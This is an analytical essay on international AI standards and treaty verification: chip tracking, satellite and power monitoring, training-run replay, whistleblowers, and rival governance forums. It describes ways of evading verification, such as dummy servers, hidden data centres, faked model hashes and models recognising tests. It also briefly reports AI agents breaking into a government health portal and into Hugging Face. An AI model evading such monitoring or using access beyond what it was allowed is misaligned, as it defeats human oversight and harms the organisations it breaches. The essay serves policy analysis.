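SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the international forum Altman proposed in July would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Those who broke the rules could presumably lose access, which would amount to a penalty. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, then admits other countries as they meet its standards. Both men would therefore use access to AI to enforce standards, much as aviation regulators use access to routes.

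The United States can already cut off foreign access to AI models by itself. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two of its newest models. A country considering either scheme would want a promise that following the rules would protect it from such orders.

The two proposals could work together, since aviation has both national regulators and an international body, but the national regulators should come first. ICAO could write useful standards because countries had agencies to apply them, whereas a forum without national regulators would depend on the companies' goodwill. Brookings Institution analysts cited by SiliconANGLE similarly urged the G7 to accept the industry's help with standards only if the result was enforceable.

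The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes creating any agency. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares it to state motor vehicle offices and predicts that models would be stuck in a queue while China, without the same constraints, pulled ahead. The worry about delays is reasonable, because a testing center as small as today's could easily become a bottleneck, but that is a reason to fund it properly. Sacks also overlooks that China already requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, although it does so mainly to control what they say.

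### Where the comparison breaks down

Aircraft change slowly. The 737 first flew in 1967, and its MAX version still took five years to certify. Manufacturers need FAA approval for any significant change to an approved design. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years to adopt, and AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

A plane crash is also hard to miss, because it leaves wreckage, flight recorders and grieving families, and investigators know where to start. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal left so little sign that nobody noticed the breach for weeks. Regulators learned to make flying safe partly by studying disasters, and Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the number killed in civilian aviation at about 185,000. AI regulators need to learn similar lessons from much smaller incidents.

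Aviation regulators can also count flights. Airlines make about 40 million a year, and the MAX fleet had made roughly half a million when the second one crashed. If a modern airliner normally has one fatal crash per five million flights, the fleet should have had 0.1 crashes on average by then, and the chance of two or more was 1 − e^(−0.1) × 1.1, or about one in 200. China could therefore conclude that something was probably wrong with the design before anyone knew what. An AI regulator has billions of conversations to count, but it can learn little from them about the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

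AI is easier to control than aircraft in one respect. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, while airlines needed days to ground several hundred aircraft. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running their copies whatever a regulator decides.

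## Whether compliance could be checked

Passengers notice when a plane doesn't arrive, but much of what an AI standard would govern happens inside data centres that outsiders never enter. Altman told the Security Council that countries should be able to verify compliance, without saying how. They would need answers to four questions:

- Did each declared training run happen as the developer described it?
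- Has anyone hidden a large run, either in a known data centre or in a secret one?
- Is the model that evaluators tested the one that people are using?
- Are the agreed protective measures switched on?

A cheat will choose whichever method of evasion the verifier is worst at detecting. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that a verification system is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is.

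*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gave an early outline of a system for checking compliance. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's parameters, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced them. Governments would also follow chips from the factory so that nobody could gather a large untracked stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) later rated 20 hardware methods by readiness and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

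| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and location checks | Who holds the chips, and where | What the chips compute; unregistered chips | Customers and sites | About a year to set up |
| Satellite images and power records | Large sites and their rough capacity | Small or disguised sites; the work inside | Very few | In use |
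| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips | Software, without further access | Site layout and equipment | Possible now, but costly |
| Records of what chips do | Undeclared training at a known site | Secret sites | Potentially everything the chips process | Years away for treaties |
| Re-running parts of a training run | False descriptions of a run | Runs that nobody declared | Parameters, data and methods | Tested on small models |
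| Access for outside evaluators | What one version can do, and its safeguards | Other versions and undisclosed internal use | Depends on the access | In use, by agreement |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Whatever they disclose | Possible now |

### Counting chips

Advanced chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that governments could therefore track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. If tracking failed, they could halt production at a handful of plants.

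Chips already sold are harder to trace. Of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One route probably runs through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

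Existing untracked chips matter less as new ones come into use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If that continued, chips made before a registry opened would provide only about 9% of the world's AI computing power two years later (1 ÷ 3.3²). A registry that started late could therefore still cover most computing power within two years, provided that it recorded nearly every new chip.

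A registry also needs a way to confirm that chips are where their owners say they are. One method sends a coded question to a chip from a server at a known location and times the reply. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km from a server in Kuala Lumpur, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply is good evidence of a chip's location unless someone has stolen the chip's secret key or taken over the server, but a slow one proves little because networks add delays. The method also can't find a chip that is switched off or in a warehouse. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of a server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

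Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which could require such checks on exported chips. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

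Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random and giving their owners a day or two to deliver them to an American embassy, which would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. This seems a clever way to replace expensive visits. However, few governments would let a rival's embassy collect their chips, so a treaty would need a neutral office.

Inspectors would learn much less from even a perfect count of AI chips than they do from a count of nuclear material. Missing plutonium is itself evidence of a possible weapon, but chips that are all accounted for can run a hospital's chatbot in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. The number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability also falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is about the same as it was in 1970.

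### Horinger from above

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a data centre without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye started from the cooling equipment in satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power a building can handle. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense racks of AI chips, about 286 megawatts in all. Cottier and Bye excluded other buildings on the campus that looked almost the same but had far less cooling.

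They then looked for signs that the four buildings were in operation. One image showed vapour over a cooling tower, and coloured smudges in another showed that fans were turning, so they concluded that three of the buildings were running. To work out which chips were inside, they used Huawei's sales over time and assumed that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated that there were about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

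The photographs are good evidence of the buildings but weak evidence of the chips. The study's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so it couldn't show whether the site complied with a treaty limit of 100,000. An inspector could probably find out in a day. The study also can't show what the chips are used for. At 40% of their top speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents could train a model past California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, but they could just as well be used to answer customers' questions.

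Satellites give useful warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the clearing of land at the site to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. That would have given other governments 20 months to ask about the site.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. An automated classifier they cite found every data centre in its sample above that size and none of the four below it. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. National totals are uncertain too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

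### Inside a known data centre

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and confirm that the machines run. They should test the machines carefully, because servers with the right labels may be dummies. American prosecutors allege that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald summarise, the scheme involved filling a site with correctly labelled dummy servers, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Visits should also be unpredictable. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a short critique by a writer with no legal training, makes the fair point that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would let an owner hide violations beforehand.

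To find out what the chips are doing, a verifier needs records that the operator can't fake. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers those counters weak against a determined cheat, because Nvidia designed them to find faults. He cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. If work began in January 2027, they would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

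Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, because engineers could add them to existing equipment. These devices could record the data that passes between chips or the power each chip draws. But neither an American nor a Chinese inspector would trust a recorder built in the other's country. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

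Power sensors have produced promising early results. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip running a small model and gave a detection program recordings of permitted work only. The program then flagged almost all the hidden training, including training disguised in several ways. Its serious weakness was that if the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was making the recordings, the program could learn to treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign that anything was wrong. A real data centre, with many thousands of chips doing different jobs, would be a much harder test.

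Small errors also matter at this scale, as they do in a plutonium plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site holds 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, together they do about 1.15 × 10²⁷ operations in a month. Even if the verifier could account for 99% of this, the missing 1% would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A missing 10% would be enough to exceed California's threshold.

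Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so governments do not have to wait for perfect monitoring devices. Inspectors who live at a site can notice much that a sensor would miss. This access also puts secrets at risk, because the inspectors who learn most about a rival's data centre are also the best placed to report its weaknesses.

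### Re-running part of a training run

A verifier can check a declared run without repeating all of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' claims about models they have trained, shows how this works:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start and end of each, with a list of the data used in between.
2. It publishes a hash of these records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The developer is now committed to one account of the run.
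3. Only then does a random draw pick the segments to check, so the developer can't have prepared those segments specially.
4. The verifier starts from the saved state, trains on the listed data, and compares the result with the state the developer recorded.

If a developer faked 5% of the segments and the verifier checked 60 at random, the chance of catching at least one fake would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. In a run of 10,000 segments, checking 60 would take only 0.6% of the original computing. If the developer faked only 1%, the chance would fall to 45%, so the method is much better at detecting an invented run than a few forbidden steps in a genuine one.

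Two honest runs of the same segment rarely match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) notes that this makes an exact replay difficult in the fast systems that developers use. The verifier therefore has to allow some difference, which a developer could exploit to cheat a little. Mathematical proofs that would avoid replay still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, kept the extra work small by combining quick tests of a model's behaviour with occasional replays, but the largest model they tried had 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

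Replay also requires the parameters, data and training code, which are a company's most closely guarded secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the replay on a small cluster that both sides have inspected and secured. The cluster would take in all of this material and release little more than a pass or a fail. Engineers still have to build such a cluster, and each side would need to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to extract the data.

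### The tested model and its safeguards

Evaluators can identify the model they tested by its hash, a code computed from the model's parameters that changes if any parameter changes. If the company's servers later report the same hash, and the report is honest, the public is using the tested model. A dishonest company could fake this report, so the verifier would need secure hardware or would have to check whether the tested model reproduces a random sample of the deployed model's answers. Companies update their models so often that these checks would have to be continuous.

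The protective measures around a model are harder to verify, since a company can switch off a filter in seconds without changing the model's parameters. Evaluators can test these measures by submitting forbidden requests from ordinary accounts. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might recognise the testers, and that evaluators learn nothing from public products about models a company uses only internally. To check those models, evaluators need the company's logs and regular access to its offices.

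Secure hardware can also keep evaluators' questions secret from a company that could otherwise train its model to answer them. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. They expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of the technology, so it is better suited to checking a cooperative company than a hostile government.

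The certified private assessors that OpenAI's June blueprint proposes to check compliance don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, a government team could be faster and more independent.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that sensors would miss, such as an order to keep a run out of the records. OpenAI's June blueprint would protect those who report severe risks or breaches of the law from retaliation. Whether anyone reports a violation depends partly on how many people know about it. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance (a made-up figure) of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. AI makes secrecy easier because a company whose AI agents do most of the research needs fewer people to know.

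Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. Neither needs new technology, but each country would be reluctant to reveal how it got its information, which would make it hard to convince a third country that a violation took place.

### When dangerous training needs fewer chips

Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and that better methods cut this number to a third every year (an invented rate). The same training would need about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. It would fall below the limit of satellite detection soon after the second year, even if chips never improved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should work for longer.

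Governments could try to restrict research, but a better training method can fit in a short file or in someone's memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that cheats with a small secret site would still want to use large, monitored clusters, where inspectors could look for forbidden methods. But inspectors would have to read the companies' newest ideas to recognise those methods, and they could pass what they learned to a rival.

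Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing power can hold forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI systems, so that society has time to prepare before a new ability becomes cheap. This aim is more modest than prevention, but realistic. For example, with two years' warning of a new kind of cyberattack, a hospital could repair its software.

### A model that anyone can download

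Open-weight models are the easiest to test, because any institute can download the file, confirm its hash and run whatever tests it likes without the developer's help. They are also the hardest to control, because anyone else can download the file too, and a user with modest skills can train away the model's refusals. Running a copy takes only a few chips, so the methods for finding large data centres won't find small groups that use one. No verifier can confirm that people have deleted a model, so any check on a dangerous ability has to come before release.

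How well a limit among closed developers worked would also depend on what open-weight developers did. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of global model development and cite two recent open-weight releases, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. If the makers of such models stayed outside the limit and kept up their pace, anyone could download a model at the limit as soon as those makers reached it.

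A standard that covers only closed models would delay a dangerous ability only until open-weight models caught up. A standard that covers open-weight models would have to require tests before release and sometimes forbid release. Verifiers would quickly notice a forbidden release because it is public, but by then the harm might be irreversible.

### A secret state project

Unlike a company, a government that wants to cheat can close its airspace, order the power company to stay silent and imprison whistleblowers. It may also have the chips already. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled computing power, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is eight times Horinger's capacity.

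*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a government could in principle run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that other countries would probably notice the ships and factories used to build the site. An old mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be simpler still. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide.

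A site with 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that, so a site near the limit of detection could train a serious model, though it would have little capacity for experiments or for running many copies afterwards. A project at the upper end of the size range could reach the same total in a month.

A government could cheat without building anything. With a cooperative company's help, it could use 5 per cent of Colossus 2, about 55,000 H100-equivalents, at night and falsely label the work. The United States would have the most room to do this because it has far more chips than China. The Chinese government would therefore see an agreement that concentrated on searching the Chinese countryside as one-sided, with some justification.

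A state can hide a good deal next to the buildings that inspectors visit, as Iraq did. An AI inspectorate's best hope would be that a large secret project has to buy chips, use power, move staff and keep them all quiet without making a mistake that reveals it.

### How much confidence each kind of standard could support

Publication duties are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company published its safety framework on time. Auditors and employees have to check whether the company follows it, and they have a good chance of exposing a false claim that persists and that many people know is false. Governments could adopt such duties now with fairly high confidence that compliance could be checked, at least in countries where staff can speak safely.

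Test results could support moderate confidence that a company has complied. Two institutes with the same model file and the same method can check each other's work, and a hash of the file ties the result to one version of the model. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and the tests don't cover what happens after the evaluators leave. A certificate should therefore expire when the model or its safeguards change, and the company should have to provide continuous records showing that its monitoring stayed on.

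How confidently a cap on training can be verified depends on where it is set and who has to be convinced. Auditors with access to code, logs and computing bills could check today whether a few American companies were keeping to a cap. Between the United States and China, resident inspectors and satellites could probably verify a limit on the very largest runs, if it left a wide margin for error. A complete halt would be easier to check than a limit, because inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models inside. Inspectors could not rule out a hidden run on 10,000 chips under either arrangement, so neither government should sign a cap that would be dangerous to keep if the other were secretly conducting such a run.

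## Who would set the standards and who objects

Governments and companies have proposed four candidates for the authority that would write the rules and order inspections: a forum led by the United States, a network of national institutes, a body under the United Nations, and a compact among willing states. None has the support of both the United States and China, which together hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. That figure comes from the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

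### A forum led by the United States

The heads of the leading American laboratories favour American leadership, though their proposals differ slightly. At a lunch with G7 leaders in Evian on 17 June, Altman floated an international forum on standards for advanced models, potentially led by the United States, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition. Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic, DeepMind, and the G7* reports that Amodei wanted the coalition to trade in chips and critical components without China, and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead. Nobody at the lunch made a binding commitment.

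The practical case for American leadership is that the US government has legal power over most of the companies that a standard for frontier AI would cover, so it could enforce rules that other countries could only recommend.

But the United States has refused the job, at least if the job involves restraint. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. A year later President Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day, after Altman had asked the Council for common standards, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned it that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift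 toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Besides the commercial argument, the US representative warned in 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". A world authority that decided who may build the strongest systems would hold enormous power, and Altman named concentrated power as one of his two main dangers. That danger is a strong objection to a global licensing body but a very weak one to a shared method of testing, which gives nobody power over anyone. American officials have tended to reject the two together.

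The US government is willing to lead other kinds of international groups. In June, 34 other nations signed its Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a pro-growth approach. Altman's forum would both spread American AI and set rules for it. The current administration might agree to spread the technology but not to set the rules.

### The national institutes

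OpenAI's September paper on standards relies on the existing network of AI safety institutes. This avoids most of the dispute over global governance, because the institutes already work together, no country needs to ratify anything, and each government keeps its own authority.

The plan depends on CAISI, the American testing center, which the White House has sidelined. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead it, while NIST, CAISI's parent, has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the arrangement will connect to CAISI's testing. The process for deciding which models the order covers is also classified. An institute in Nairobi or Tokyo can't adopt criteria it isn't allowed to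 read, so the American government may end up using one set of criteria itself and another for the network.

### The United Nations and Shanghai

China prefers oversight through the UN. Its government does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), and at the Security Council it called for shared global governance. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries there against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI and urged them all to promote open-source models.

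These positions suit China well. Its companies publish many of the best open-weight models, and a UN process gives it a vote that a club of democracies would not. China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it mainly as a way for countries to innovate together, so China's support for global governance does not imply support for limits on frontier models. Neither China nor the United States joined the group of mostly European leaders who called for binding safety measures in September 2026.

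The UN's AI bodies are new and have little power. All 193 member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in May 2027. The scientific panel that reports to the dialogue has 40 members from every region. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

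The members also want different things from a UN body than Altman does. In the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN agency that followed its members' wishes would probably spend its early years on training and computing power and develop common tests for American models later.

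### Willing states and the Manchester Compact

On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

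That last request goes well beyond OpenAI's September paper, which left inspection to national governments. It is odd to address the first request to a company, because only the governments that signed could make a test mandatory, each in its own market.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney about the group and got a yes within ten minutes. Carney has suggested a global "technology stability" body to help set norms. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

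By the next day, the number of signatories had risen to 21 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Countries outside Europe also signed at the launch, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But only five of the ten members of the institutes' network signed then. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands had joined an American-led partnership on AI supply chains that June, so the signatories are not a bloc against Washington.

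The willing states lack frontier developers. They can set conditions for selling a model to their citizens, which matters to any company that wants their business, but they can't inspect a data centre in Tennessee. A compact among them would mostly regulate the use of AI built in other countries.

Britain is trying to bring in the countries that build AI. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the leaders of AI companies were telling governments they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "they are right". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents,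 independent checks, and beneficial use.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the European Union, which makes it a better venue for agreeing on AI standards than groups that leave some of them out. But it works by consensus, so any one of them can weaken the text. Britain would also be asking the group to change direction, because at a G20 meeting in 2026, under the American presidency, both the United States and China signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage laws written specifically for AI. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* explains that countries are supposed to apply their existing rules for each sector and legislate only for "novel considerations" that those rules miss. A British negotiator could argue that loss of control over AI is clearly such a consideration.

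Britain has no frontier AI law to offer as a model. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. That order has some merit if a national law would drive developers elsewhere. But a compact with "independent checks" needs someone with the legal power to carry them out, and Britain's AISI still tests models by agreement with the companies.

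### What the other speakers asked for

Altman was one of four outside speakers at the Security Council on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, went furthest and called for licensing frontier AI. Altman had once proposed the same thing, but OpenAI's paper ruled it out two days before the meeting. Bengio argued that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions", Stanciuc reports. He acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed what the agents did that summer.

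His argument is awkward for OpenAI's position. Altman told the same meeting that a developer should not train a model without a strong case for control. If so, somebody has to be able to reject a weak case. Opponents of licensing usually argue that the authority may know less than the applicant, and that a government could use its power to punish a company it dislikes. The second is already a concern in the United States, where Trump has boasted of his administration's "criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name.

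Amodei's requests were closer to Altman's. He asked governments to find ways to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. He also wanted them to agree not to let AI build biological weapons. That is a shrewd place to start because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons and no government would defend the practice in public. But the request is in tension with his June proposal to keep China out of the chip trade, since China has a veto on the Council. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while withholding technology from each other.

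Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, spoke by video link. He had unusual standing because OpenAI's agents had broken into his company two months before. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and in 2023 Delangue argued to the US House science committee that open models spread economic gains to small companies and make developers more accountable. Licensing would burden his business more than Altman's, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

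### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which have both stayed out of the larger initiatives, are talking to each other about AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official dialogue on the subject. The last such dialogue had taken place in May 2024, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap of more than two years that followed remarkable.

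At a summit in Washington in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

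The channel could still be useful. It is the closest equivalent yet to the contact points under the nuclear accident convention, and it links the two countries whose AI systems are most likely to cause trouble for each other. Neither country has published what would count as an incident or how quickly it would have to contact the other.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for keeping such talks narrow. They want technical experts to exchange good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. This seems the most likely way to keep both sides talking. But a shared limit on frontier capability would involve nearly all the topics they exclude, so the two countries could use such talks to prepare for a limit but not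 to agree on one.

### A company that helps to write its own rules

The most common objection to Altman's proposals is that a regulated company should not design its regulator. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, calls the executives' G7 proposal "obviously self-serving". In his view, they want to avoid different rules in every country, much as they want to avoid different rules in each US state. He argues that technical standards alone would solve that problem for the companies and let governments "appear to be doing something".

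Altman answers that he is asking governments to take charge. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", he told the G7. He told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Also, nobody outside the labs knows enough to write a good test of automated research. A company can have a selfish motive for a sound proposal, so it helps to look at how OpenAI has behaved when a specific law was about to bind it.

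| When | Law or proposal | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | The EU's AI Act | Lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems |
| May 2023 | A US licensing agency | Altman proposed it |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047, on safety plans, audits and liability | Opposed it |
| August 2025 | California's SB 53, on published safety frameworks | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead |
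| July 2026 | The laws of California, New York and Illinois | Praised them and warned states against adding much more |
| September 2026 | Four more California bills | Endorsed them, having earlier declined to back some |

*TIME* reported OpenAI's lobbying in Europe in June 2023, a month after Altman had urged the Senate to require licences. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that rules on frontier safety belonged at the federal level and that the bill would slow innovation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also used his own money to help finance Leading the Future, a political fund that announced in November 2025 that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's RAISE Act.

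On 15 July 2026, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned of "policy creep" and "a patchwork of state laws", and wrote that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Eight weeks later, after the Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra, he endorsed the four California bills. He attributed the change to the jump in capabilities. A more cynical explanation is that the company needed political support in Sacramento, and both may be true.

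Since 2024 OpenAI has fairly consistently favoured federal rules over state ones, and disclosure requirements over requirements to obtain permission. It has resisted the laws that would have exposed it to the most legal risk, then accepted milder versions once they were in force. Governments should therefore listen to its advice on how to measure things but give less weight to its views on how much power the regulator needs.

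### Who would pay, and who would be left out

Compliance costs can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), they would consume 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20 per cent at a rival with $100 million. Lehane would limit the rules to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York roughly do. This protects start-ups, but perhaps not mid-sized challengers just above the threshold.

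Open-weight developers can't comply, however much they spend, if the standard requires continuous monitoring of users or the ability to switch a model off. Altman has asked for standards that support open and closed developers alike. To do that, standard-setters would have to specify the result a safeguard must achieve and let developers choose the means. For some dangerous abilities, there may be no safeguard that works once the weights are public.

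Another complaint is about the promise of access to AI for countries that follow the forum's rules. To governments such as Sierra Leone's or China's, this can look like a supplier dictating how its customers behave. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Security Council in 2025 for a global framework to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Defenders of Altman's idea can point to the nuclear bargain, and a written rule with a right of appeal would be better than the cut-offs that the US government can already order. Much depends on who decides whether a country has broken the rules, and a forum in which the United States was both chair and main supplier would be a poor judge. The threat of losing access is also limited, because a country cut off from an American model can download a Chinese one.

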